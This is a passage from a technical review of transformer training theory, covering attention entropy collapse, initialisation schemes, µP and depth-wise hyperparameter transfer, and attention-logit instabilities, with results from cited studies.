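With 1,024 orthogonal tokens, $\sqrt{\log T}$ is 2.63, so the scores cross the threshold at a standard deviation of about 3.7. Dividing scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to keep their standard deviation near 1. The threshold rises slowly with context length, reaching about 5.3 at a million tokens.

At realistic lengths the change is gradual and starts at about 1.9 for 1,024 tokens, which is half the threshold. The random variation in the denominator depends on the squares of its terms, and squaring $e^a$ gives $e^{2a}$, which doubles the score $a$. The highest scores therefore dominate the variation at half the scale at which they dominate the sum.

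The formula of Cowsik and colleagues also predicts that attention concentrates, but at the wrong standard deviation. For 1,024 orthogonal tokens, it puts the change near 2.6, and it predicts that in a long sequence each token switches abruptly to attending to a single other token. Giorlandino and Goldt found that the change above the threshold is gradual, with the sum of the squared attention weights in a row approaching $1-\beta_c/\beta$. At $\beta=1.8$ this limit is 0.21, the same as for attention spread evenly over about five tokens, however long the sequence is.

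Large attention scores keep the outputs of different tokens distinct. In the limit of long sequences, attention below the threshold gives every token the same output, whereas at $\beta = 1.8$ it raises a similarity of 0.1 only to 0.39. But the outputs differ because each token copies a different random selection of tokens, and training then has to undo that selection. Skip connections can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small query and key weights with strong skip connections.

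The threshold suggests another use for layer normalisation. If the squared length of orthogonal tokens doubles, $\beta_c$ halves, so growing representations can push attention into entropy collapse even if the query and key weights stay the same. Layer normalisation prevents this by holding their length fixed.

### Trainability diagrams and the BERT tests

Repeating the calculation for every layer gives a trainability diagram, a map of which combinations of $\beta$ and skip strength avoid both kinds of collapse at a given depth. Below the threshold, the attention step is simple. It multiplies the ratio of the tokens' shared part to their individual part by

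$$1+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{s^2},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ sets the variance of the value weights and $s$ is the strength of the skip connection. An ordinary skip connection has $s=1$.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested the diagram on 60-layer post-norm BERT-style models. They trained these to fill in hidden words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They used value weights with $\sigma_v^2 = 0.2$. Applying their rule to orthogonal tokens, and including the small effect of the MLPs, gives the following similarities.

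| Skip strength | Calculated similarity after 60 layers | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.999 | failed |
| 1.5 | about 0.93 | trained |
| 2 | about 0.7 | trained |

A similarity of 0.93 is high but evidently leaves enough difference between tokens for training to start. Before training, the measured similarities closely matched the theory's predictions through all 60 layers.

These three models used a standard software initialisation for the queries and keys, with $\beta$ at about 0.02, far below the threshold of 1.41. To test entropy collapse, Giorlandino and Goldt set $\beta$ to 1.8, and the models failed at all three skip strengths. Rank collapse would not explain the failure, because those models had only 12 layers, too few for rank collapse according to the theory. In a separate test with a single layer, large initial query and key weights quickly drove the entropy of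 attention close to zero, while small ones let the model learn varied attention patterns.

This is a cleaner test than the Food-101 fit, because the diagram contains no weights learned from the training runs. But the few settings tested lie well inside their regions, so the runs confirm that the regions exist but don't locate their boundaries. BERT also lets every token attend to every other, whereas in a causal model the theory describes only late tokens, because early ones see too little context to be in the symmetrical arrangement.

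Giorlandino and Goldt also tried subtracting the average value from attention's output, which is similar to the remedy proposed by Nait Saada and colleagues. In preliminary runs, 30-layer models with this change trained from initial settings where ordinary attention failed.

### Gradients that vanish where training succeeds

Noci and colleagues showed that the gradients for the query and key weights vanish once all tokens are alike. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated that, for long sequences, these gradients also vanish when $\beta$ is below the threshold, even if the tokens are all different. Measurements on attention with up to 8,192 tokens agreed, with gradients close to zero when $\beta$ was below half the threshold.

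The average of many unrelated vectors is close to zero. Changing the weights slightly leaves it close to zero, so the output hardly changes and the gradient is small. Gradients would be larger if a few tokens dominated, but that is entropy collapse. Taken literally, the theory leaves no initial setting from which attention can learn, yet models with small $\beta$ do train.

Giorlandino and Goldt explain that the result holds only at the first step. The token embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections whatever the value of $\beta$, so the first update changes them and makes some tokens more similar to each other than to the rest. The calculation assumed that all pairs of tokens are equally similar, so it no longer applies, and the query and key gradients can grow.

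This is plausible, since training has to make some tokens more closely related than others anyway. One could test it by freezing the embeddings of a one-layer model at the start and checking whether attention learns more slowly. The optimiser may also contribute. The gradients are small but not zero at any finite length. All these runs used AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so small gradients can still produce steps of normal size.

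In either case, the forward calculation predicted which models would train, but the gradient calculation alone would have predicted that none of them could learn where to attend.

### DeepScaleLM

*Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) uses signal-propagation formulas to build DeepScaleLM, a method for training very deep transformers. The formulas follow the variance and correlation of activations and gradients through each component, and account for dropout and repeated embeddings within a sequence. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the paper's estimate of the correlation between input tokens is about 0.23, so the orthogonal tokens assumed in other theories are an idealisation. When tested on an untrained transformer with real text, the formulas had an average error of 6.8%.

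DeepScaleLM sets the initial weights so that every sublayer's output has a variance of 1. In a model with $N$ layers, it then multiplies this output by $\sqrt{2/N}$ and the residual stream by $\sqrt{1-2/N}$ before adding them. The squares of the two multipliers sum to 1, so the variance of the stream stays at 1.

At initialisation, any two multipliers for the residual stream and the sublayer output would work equally well if their squares sum to 1. This changes during training because sublayer outputs become positively correlated with the stream. Their sum then has a larger variance than the formula predicts, and normalisation shrinks the gradients. When Kedia and colleagues set the squared sublayer multiplier to 0.1, gradients vanished after 50,000 training steps. With 0.5, a 96-layer model diverged. Making the multiplier depend on depth reduces these problems, but the reason for doing so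 comes from what happens after initialisation.

Kedia and colleagues then compared post-norm BERT models of different shapes, making deeper models narrower to keep the parameter count between 156 and 185 million. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), where lower is better.

| Layers | Width | Standard model | DeepScaleLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| 48 | 512 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
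| 192 | 256 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| 768 | 128 | diverged | 18.4 |

The 192-layer model did slightly better than a standard 24-layer model with twice as many parameters, which scored 13.2. At 12 layers, the method made the model worse. At 768 layers, it made training possible, but the model did worst of the four, perhaps because it was so narrow.

The gains were smaller in GPT-style models, which predict the next token as current language models do. A standard 12-layer pre-norm model had a perplexity of 11.6, and a 48-layer model with DeepScaleLM and slightly fewer parameters had 11.2. The method helped post-norm models more. Perplexity fell from 12.7 to 11.5 at 12 layers, but the 48-layer version reached only 11.7. For next-token prediction, the method mainly improved post-norm training, and the extra depth helped little.

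Kedia and colleagues tested the effect of the initial weights separately by keeping the multipliers fixed. A 192-layer pre-norm model scored 17.0 with their initial weights and 38.2 with Xavier initialisation, a common method that sets the variance based on a layer's width. A 96-layer model scored 17.9 with their weights and 20.5 with a fixed standard deviation of 0.02. The initial scale therefore mattered even when the strength of the branches was fixed.

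They attribute most of the trouble with Xavier initialization to its large query and key weights. Doubling the initial scale of those weights made gradients grow by a factor of 10,000 through 192 layers. Noci and colleagues had used larger attention scores to help a six-layer model, but models that followed their proposals diverged at 96 and 192 layers.

Kedia and colleagues also argue that dropout prevents rank collapse, because zeroing different activations in different tokens makes the tokens less alike. Under their formula, an MLP with 10% dropout moves token correlations towards about 0.65. They attribute part of this effect to ReLU, but under the same formula the MLP never lowers the correlation without dropout, so a model trained without dropout lacks this protection.

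According to Kedia and colleagues, the formulas remain approximately accurate after training. In a 64-layer model with 30 billion parameters, the gradient variance still followed the predicted curve after 150,000 steps. This is useful evidence at a realistic scale, but it concerns only the overall size of gradients.

### A bound that covers trained weights

A different approach is to work out an architecture's worst-case behaviour over all weights in an allowed range. Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, calculate how many layers a network can have before its activations or gradients might exceed the largest number the computer can store. Their result also holds during and after training, as long as the weights stay within the range.

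Each block can be described by two exponents. The growth exponent measures how fast the block's output can grow with the size of its input. If it is 1, output grows at most in proportion to input, and the residual stream can grow exponentially with depth. If it is above 1, which can happen when a block multiplies two functions of its input, the stream can grow doubly exponentially and overflow within a few layers. The sensitivity exponent measures how fast the block's Jacobian can grow with the size of its input.

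Attention without normalisation has a growth exponent of 1 and a sensitivity exponent of 2. Normalising the inputs to the queries and keys lowers the sensitivity exponent to 1. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, the model diverged without normalisation and trained stably with this change alone.

The guarantee is conservative. If each block can lengthen the stream by at most 10% and the largest storable number is about $3\times10^{38}$, the leading term of the formula guarantees roughly 30 layers with a sensitivity exponent of 2 and roughly 43 with an exponent of 1. A deeper network may still train, because real networks rarely behave as badly as the worst case.

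As Gu and colleagues point out, their threshold has little to do with the edge of chaos. It concerns overflow, not whether tokens stay distinct, so a network whose tokens have all collapsed to one direction could still pass the test.

### How OLMo 2 got its initial weights

A theoretical trainability diagram is only one of many ways developers of large models can choose initial weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the choice for OLMo 2, a family of openly documented language models with up to 32 billion parameters. During training of the previous version, OLMo-0424, the loss and the gradient had spiked, and the spikes became more frequent in larger models.

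OLMo-0424 started with smaller weights in later layers. At a width of 4,096, its formula gives the output matrices a standard deviation of 0.011 in the first layer and 0.002 in the 32nd. OLMo 2 instead uses a standard deviation of 0.02 for every weight in every layer, the same value BERT had earlier used by default.

Signal-propagation measurements did enter the choice. Citing Cowsik and colleagues as inspiration, the OLMo 2 developers passed 50 documents through randomly initialised models and computed a growth exponent,

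$$\lambda = \frac{1}{L}\log\frac{\lVert v'\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the average activation vectors at the first and last layers. They did the same for gradients. Both exponents were closer to zero with the new weights than with the old ones, at every width they tried. They also looked at how activation and gradient sizes changed with width, because this affects whether learning rates carry over from small models to large ones.

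This procedure uses Cowsik and colleagues' idea but not their formulas, and it has no counterpart to their angle exponent. It also averages the vectors over documents and tokens before taking the length, so the result depends on how similar the token vectors are as well as how long they are. The average of many vectors of length 1 with pairwise similarity $\rho$ has length about $\sqrt\rho$. If the similarity rose from 0.1 to 0.9, that length would triple even though no token vector had grown. The exponent could therefore be near zero while the token vectors were shrinking, because they were also becoming more similar.

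The developers also compared the old and new weights directly. They shortened the warm-up so that the old weights quickly produced loss spikes, then trained with the new weights in the same setting. The new run had no loss spikes, and the share of gradient measurements at least seven standard deviations from their recent average fell from 0.40% to 0.03%. The model learned slightly more slowly, but the developers made up for this by adjusting other settings.

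That comparison is stronger evidence for the new weights than the growth exponents are, because it measured the problem the new weights were meant to solve. It doesn't show that the same weights would suit another architecture. OLMo 2 also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which makes the size of that output almost independent of the scale of the output matrix. Without this normalisation, larger output weights in later layers would also increase those layers' contributions.

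## Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

A learning rate that works for a small model may not work for a large one, and testing many rates on the large model takes a lot of compute. Developers would rather find a good rate on a small model and use it to calculate the rate for the large one. They can't do this with the variance recursion for initial weights, because it describes a network before its first update. Theorists therefore added a second requirement, that one gradient step should change each layer's activations by an amount that does not depend on width.

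### One hidden layer under Adam

A hidden layer of width $n$ computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} h_j$ from activations $h_j$. If the activations have typical size 1 and the weights have their usual random initial values, of typical size $1/\sqrt n$, then $z_i$ also has typical size 1.

Because Adam rescales each gradient by its recent typical size, one step moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. For a single example, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i h_j$, and Adam's first step changes the weight by $-\eta$ times the sign of that product. If the same example comes through again, the pre-activation has changed by

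$$\Delta z_i = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n} |h_j| .$$

As with plain gradient descent, all $n$ terms have the same sign, so the change grows in proportion to $\eta n$. To keep the change constant, $\eta$ has to shrink as $1/n$.

If the activations are Gaussian with variance 1, the average of $|h_j|$ is about 0.8. Moving from width 256 to width 4,096 then gives:

| Width | Learning rate | Change in a pre-activation | Change in a weight, relative to its initial size |
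|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 3.3 | 6.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.0000625 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

With the old learning rate, the first step would move each pre-activation in the wide network by more than three times its original size. Dividing the rate by 16 restores the behaviour of the narrow network.

The calculation depends on the update lining up with the activations it multiplies. Researchers call this alignment, which here is unrelated to an AI system's goals. If their signs were unrelated, the terms would mostly cancel and the sum would grow only as $\sqrt n$, so dividing the learning rate by 4 would be enough.

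### The maximal update parametrisation

A parametrisation is a set of rules for changing the initial weights, fixed multipliers and learning rates as a model grows. The standard one gives each weight matrix an initial variance of one over its input width and uses a single learning rate throughout. Greg Yang and Edward Hu applied the requirement on updates to every layer in 2021 and obtained the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. With Adam, making a model 16 times wider changes its settings as follows:

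| Part of the model | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |
| Output matrix | divided by 256 | divided by 16 |

The embedding table keeps its learning rate because it looks up a vector for each token and does not sum across the width. The output matrix needs smaller initial weights because gradients reach the last hidden layer through it. Training therefore aligns changes in that layer's activations with the output weights, so the resulting change in the output is a sum of $n$ terms with the same sign. µP also divides attention scores by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$, on the grounds that training makes queries and keys correlated.

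As width grows, networks under µP approach a common limit, so a learning rate that works well at one width should work well at another. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned this into a tuning method called µTransfer. According to *σTransfer* (2026), the method carried settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, and the search for those settings used about 7% as much compute as one pretraining run. Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Command A used variants of µP.

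The common limit makes transfer plausible but does not prove that the best learning rate converges. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof, for deep linear networks trained with plain gradient descent, but the evidence for transformers is experimental.

### Adding layers

µP covers width only. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings tuned on a 12-layer image model transferred well to wider models of the same depth, but not to a much deeper one.

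Extensions to depth multiply each residual branch by $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the $1/\sqrt L$ scaling that keeps tokens distinct at initialisation. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for $\alpha = 1$ and calls the resulting parametrisation CompleteP.

They require each layer's update to contribute about $1/L$ of the total change in the residual stream, so under Adam the learning rate has to scale as $L^{\alpha-1}$. Going from 2 layers to 128 then divides the learning rate by 8 if $\alpha = 0.5$ and leaves it unchanged if $\alpha = 1$.

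Now suppose a branch multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. An update changes their product by

$$w_2\,\Delta w_1 + w_1\,\Delta w_2 + \Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2 .$$

The last term is the nonlinear part of the change. If the weights move an eighth as far, it becomes eight times smaller relative to the other terms. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each block of a very deep network therefore behaves almost like a linear function of its own weights, which theorists call lazy learning. The best settings for a shallow network depend partly on the nonlinear term, so there is no reason to expect them to suit a deep network, where that term is relatively much smaller. With $\alpha = 1$, the term's relative size does not depend on depth.

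Dey and colleagues trained pre-norm language models of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and the best initial weight scale stayed put only with $\alpha = 1$. They then trained models with 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. For the largest size they compared two shapes:

| Layers | Width | Loss with µP | Loss with $\alpha=0.5$ | Loss with CompleteP | Compute CompleteP saved over µP |
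|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 | 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The savings are estimated from a curve of loss against compute, fitted to three model sizes. The µP models used settings carried over from a two-layer model without retuning, so part of the saving reflects how poorly those settings suited a deep model. CompleteP reduced the disadvantage of extra depth, but the 179-layer CompleteP model still had a higher loss than the 32-layer µP model.

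Researchers had disagreed about whether settings can transfer across depth, and Yang and three co-authors had argued in 2023 that no value of $\alpha$ allows it. Later work supports $\alpha = 1$. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also found that this value allows transfer across depth. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tested newer optimisers, including Shampoo and Muon. A rule like CompleteP worked across width and depth with Shampoo, while a rule modelled on the earlier $\alpha = 0.5$ scheme failed across depth with Muon.

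Theories of initialisation do not easily explain this result. With $\alpha = 1$, the random contributions of $L$ layers add up to only about $1/\sqrt L$, so a very deep network barely changes its input at initialisation. The usual tests of signal propagation favour $\alpha = 0.5$, yet it trained worse than $\alpha = 1$.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) explains this conflict by following the network through training. Dynamical mean-field theory tracks the averages used in ordinary mean-field theory, along with averages that compare activations at different training steps and the corresponding averages for gradients. In the infinite limit, these averages follow definite equations, and each neuron behaves like an independent random draw given the averages. The theory does not require the weights to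 be independent of the data, an assumption that was the main weakness of the earlier recursions.

In the equations, the choice of $\alpha$ involves a trade-off as the depth $L$ grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the random initial layers still shape the residual stream but the weights inside each block freeze, whereas with $\alpha = 1$ the initial structure fades but the attention weights still change during training. In vision transformers trained with $\alpha = 0.5$, the query and key weights moved by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt L$, as calculated.

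A model with multi-head attention can get wider through larger heads or more heads, and Bordelon and colleagues found that these lead to different limits. If the heads grow while their number stays fixed, stable training with stochastic gradient descent requires the µP rule of dividing attention scores by the head dimension $d_k$. In this limit, all heads in a layer learn the same attention pattern, so extra heads add nothing. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps, the variance between heads fell roughly as $1/d_k^2$ under this rule, but did not fall when the scores were divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and the learning rate was adjusted to match.

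If the number of heads grows instead, the heads stay different from one another. Each head is an independent draw from a distribution that changes during training, and the model's output becomes predictable because it averages over many heads. Dey and colleagues widened their models this way, keeping every head at 64 dimensions.

In small language models trained with Adam, increasing the head size $d_k$ helped much more when attention scores were divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ than by $d_k$, which fits the prediction that identical heads waste capacity. But the exact equations cover only stochastic gradient descent and a fixed number of steps, and Bordelon and colleagues used rougher scaling arguments to extend them to Adam.

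### Learning rates above the predicted limit

The same infinite-width reasoning makes two predictions about the standard parametrisation that don't match ordinary practice. With plain gradient descent, a step changes each of the network's outputs (logits) by an amount proportional to $\eta n$, the learning rate times the width. Learning rates that shrink more slowly than $1/n$ should therefore make training unstable in wide networks, while rates that shrink as $1/n$ should stop the hidden layers from learning features.

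Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the best learning rates often shrink only as about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the network's width. Going from width 256 to width 4,096 then means dividing the learning rate by 4, instead of the 16 that $1/n$ scaling would give. The networks trained stably and learned features.

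Finite width was the obvious suspect, since small errors could build up over many layers or steps. But the gap was even larger in two-layer networks that saw each example once. Haas and colleagues instead traced it to the loss function. With squared error, the gradient at the output is $f - y$, where $f$ is the logit and $y$ the target, so growing logits produce growing gradients. Classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy, for which the gradient is

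$$\mathrm{softmax}(f) - y .$$

Each entry of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits lies between −1 and 1, however large the logits become. The logits can therefore diverge while the activations and gradients inside the network stay bounded. Haas and colleagues call this "controlled divergence". For plain gradient descent in networks of width $n$ with at least two hidden layers, it occurs when the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ but more slowly than $1/n$. When the learning rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the hidden layers learn at a rate that does not depend on width. If it shrinks more slowly than that, the hidden activations diverge too and training fails.

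In tests on fully connected networks up to 16,384 neurons wide, the largest stable learning rate shrank with width $n$ as about $1/n$ for squared error and $1/\sqrt n$ for cross-entropy, as the revised theory predicts. The theory also predicts that cross-entropy will have a large advantage over squared error in the standard parametrisation but not under µP, and experiments on three image datasets confirmed this.

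The results were less clear-cut for transformers trained with Adam. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the best learning rate shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ when layer normalisation had learnable scales, and closer to $1/n$ when it didn't. Haas and colleagues attribute the difference to the scales, which tolerate large learning rates and benefit from them.

The width calculation was therefore correct, but it was wrong to assume that any diverging quantity ruins training. Large logits may still cause other problems. Haas and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that they contribute to overconfident predictions.

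### Do updates line up with activations?

µP's learning rates also depend on the assumption that updates and activations stay aligned as training continues. In the largest comparison of parametrisations, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of language models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They measured alignment as an exponent, which is 0.5 if weights and activations are unrelated and 1 if they line up fully. In the MLP layers it never exceeded 0.8. In the output layer it briefly passed 0.9 under µP and was much lower for most of training.

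All four parametrisations tested could transfer settings from small models to large ones, as long as each type of layer had its own learning rate. With these separate rates, the standard parametrisation did better than µP. Its second-largest model beat the largest µP model despite having only 57% as many parameters. µP had an advantage in earlier comparisons because it used a separate rate for each layer type, while the standard parametrisation used only one rate.

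Haas and colleagues dispute the explanation. Everett and colleagues had measured the alignment of the whole weight matrix with the whole activation vector, which mixes the initial weights with the updates. When Haas and colleagues measured the updates separately, their alignment with the activations declined during training but hardly depended on width, as µP assumes. They also found that the winning recipe stops transferring on image data. They attribute this to the output matrix, whose effect on the logits grows roughly as $1+\sqrt{n/d_{\mathrm{out}}}$, where $n$ is the width and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the number of possible outputs. Between widths 256 and 4,096, this rises by a factor of 1.2 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens but 3.5 for ten image classes. With a large vocabulary, the problem can therefore go unnoticed until the language model is wide enough.

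*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports, by contrast, that µP's assumptions about alignment held only briefly at the start of training. The derivation for one hidden layer used a single example, but the paper's language models processed about a million tokens per step. Each token changes the weights, which affects the layer's output for every other token. If the tokens are unrelated, the combined effect of the other tokens on a given token exceeds that token's effect on itself by a factor of about $\sqrt{B/n}$, where $B$ is the number of tokens per step and $n$ is the width. For a width of 2,048, this factor is about 23.

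Kosson and colleagues attribute most of the learning-rate transfer later in training to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from updates, and the relative size of an update then depends only on the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Practitioners who use µP often divide the learning rate by 16 and multiply the decay coefficient by 16, which leaves the product unchanged. µP therefore reduces the relative size of updates only temporarily, and its lasting benefit is a gentler start to training. Kosson and colleagues could sometimes reproduce that benefit without µP by using a longer, exponential warm-up.

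Part of this disagreement comes from how alignment is measured. Kosson and colleagues compare an update's effect with its total size over all directions, while Haas and colleagues compare that effect with the most the update could stretch any input. An update spread over many directions can look poorly aligned by the first measure and well aligned by the second.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) changed one rule at a time in models of up to about a billion parameters. Raising only the embedding table's learning rate made settings transfer about as well under the standard parametrisation as under µP. Their standard version already divided every learning rate by the width $n$, so the experiment does not test the $1/n$ rule for hidden layers, but it suggests that most of µP's other changes matter little under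 AdamW.

### What transfer leaves open

These rules predict the best learning rate, but they assume a fixed number of training steps. In practice, larger models train on more data. With tokens per parameter and batch size held fixed, a model 16 times wider needs about 256 times as many steps. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best peak learning rate is smaller for longer runs, even under µP, and added a separate correction for training length.

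The rules also do not predict the loss at the best learning rate. Haas and colleagues found that the best rate for networks in the standard parametrisation, trained with squared error, closely followed the $1/n$ rule, but wider networks did not keep improving. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore measure transfer and final loss separately. They predict a larger model's loss from a curve whose constants they fit to the losses of smaller trained models.

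Loss is a poor predictor of particular abilities. Of Dey and colleagues' 32-layer models, the $\alpha=0.5$ model had a higher loss than the µP model, but both averaged 54.3% on a set of language tasks. The µP model was better at predicting the last word of a passage (54.3% against 51.7%) and worse at yes-or-no questions (58.4% against 61.3%).

Dynamical mean-field theory could in principle predict more, because its equations determine the network's output on any input after a given sequence of training batches. But solving them for realistic models takes so much computation that Bordelon and colleagues mostly trained large networks instead.

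## Instabilities that develop during training

A transformer can start with well-chosen weights, train normally for thousands of steps, and then fail. A calculation at initialisation can show which quantities would change most if the weights grew. Whether they grow depends on the data, the optimiser and the learning rate, so most useful warnings have come from measurements taken during training.

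### How attention logits grow

The best-studied failure starts with the attention scores, or attention logits. Each logit is the product of a query and a key, so if training makes the query and key matrices ten times as large, the logits become a hundred times as large. The same growth in an ordinary layer's weights makes its output only ten times as large. In *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found no other quantity in their models that depended on the square of the weight size, so attention logits are the first to become large.

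Softmax turns large logits into concentrated attention. For one of 1,024 tokens to receive 99% of the attention, its logit must exceed the lowest by at least 11.5, according to a formula in *Learning Less Is More* (2026). Logits in the thousands can easily differ by that much. Logits this large also make attention very sensitive to the weights. If a logit is 1,000, a 1% change in the query moves it by 10, which can switch nearly all the attention from one token to another.

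Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, gave this state its name. They measured the entropy of each row of attention weights $a_j$,

$$-\sum_j a_j \log a_j ,$$

which is $\log T$ if a token attends equally to $T$ tokens and zero if it attends to only one. Entropy collapse can also occur at initialisation if the query and key weights start out too large, but Zhai and colleagues studied how it develops in models that start normally.

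They proved a lower limit on the entropy. Let $\sigma$ be the product of the largest singular values of two matrices, the combined query-key matrix and the matrix of dot products between tokens. For large $\sigma$, the limit is roughly $T\sigma e^{-\sigma}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, evenly spread attention has an entropy of 6.9, and the exact limit falls from 6.4 at $\sigma=5$ to 0.48 at $\sigma=10$ and 0.00004 at $\sigma=20$. Moderate growth in the weights therefore makes collapse possible, although the entropy on ordinary inputs may stay well above the limit.

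To test whether collapse causes instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied the logits of an image model by ten partway through training. Doing this at epoch 10, during warm-up, reduced the entropy to near zero, raised the curvature of the loss above the level at which gradient steps overshoot, and made training unstable. At epoch 50, after warm-up, it lowered the entropy less and the model recovered, but the model ended up less accurate than an undisturbed one. The initial weights were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the different outcomes.

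Multiplying the logits gives better evidence than a correlation, but it also changes everything the model computes. Wortsman and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that treats each logit separately, and training still failed as the logits grew. Concentrated attention therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Normalising queries and keys

Query-key normalisation applies layer normalisation to every query and key before taking their dot product. Without learned scales, each then has length $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries. Their dot product is at most $d_k$, so the logit, which is the dot product divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is at most $\sqrt{d_k}$, or 8 when $d_k = 64$. Scaling up the query and key weight matrices no longer makes the logits larger. Learned scales can raise the limit only by growing.

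With this change, Wortsman and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3, hundreds of times higher than usual. µP did not remove the need for query-key normalisation at high learning rates. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar normalisation in language models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

Zhai and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, σReparam, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a learned number. Without it, an image model diverged under seven of the eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up they tried. With σReparam and no layer normalisation before the sublayers, the model trained under all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

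Another option is to act only when logits become too large. In low-precision experiments, *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compares shrinking the queries and keys with replacing each score $s$ by $c\tanh(s/c)$, which can't exceed $c$. Both methods rescued all four training runs. The cap also blocks most of the gradient from very large scores. Capping the scores but letting their gradient through unchanged was not enough in one run, where the loss ended at 11.3 instead of about 3.5.

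### Forecasting divergence from smaller models

Wortsman and colleagues showed that logit growth also occurs in small models if the learning rate is high enough. They trained models of several sizes without query-key normalisation and recorded the largest logit in the first block at step 2,000 of a planned 100,000. Every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of this logit against model size. The curve for a rate of 0.01 crossed 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters, so they predicted that a model of that size would diverge. When they trained one, it diverged, and its logit was close to the value the curve had predicted.

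This prediction about a larger model relied on measurements taken during training, and Wortsman and colleagues found that measurements from much earlier than step 2,000 were uninformative. Theory explained why logits were worth monitoring, but the growth curve and the level at which logits become dangerous came from experiments.

That danger level does not apply to every model. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found that some runs diverged once their logits passed about 4,000 at high learning rates, or about 1,800 with noisy data. Noisy data did not make the weights grow, so it seems to cause a different kind of failure. But *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in the finished model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the logits stayed near that level during further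 training.

Gu and colleagues replayed the last steps of a run without layer normalisation. The largest logit rose from 40,000 to 6.2 billion in about 30 steps, while the residual stream stayed far below the largest number the computer could store. The failure therefore seems to have come from the backward pass. Two other versions of the model stayed stable despite large logits. Gu and colleagues concluded that the size of the logits matters less than how much they change when the residual stream changes.

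Wortsman and colleagues also used their measurements to look for undescribed problems. They found that gradients shrank as model size and learning rate increased, and they explained this by signal propagation. Larger weights make each block's output larger, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and the final layer normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the stream. Adam divides by the gradient size plus a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, so its updates also shrink once gradients are about that small. Lowering the constant to $10^{-15}$ improved a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

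*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) tries to predict divergence from the untrained network. The method summarises how the layers transform their inputs as a set of eigenvalues and measures the share with magnitude close to 1. This share was high (0.80) in models without normalisation, and 81 of those 84 models diverged. But none of the five normalised designs diverged under standard settings, so checking for normalisation alone would have predicted all but three of the outcomes. Predicting which normalised models fail would be a harder test.

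### Outlier features

Some instabilities involve only a few neurons and hardly show up in averages. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) found that the overall size of the weights and of most activations in OLMo 7B 0724 fell during training. But ten activations in the embedding layer ended up larger than any at initialisation, and deeper layers had fewer such outliers. Merrill suggests that both trends may have contributed to the model's unstable training.

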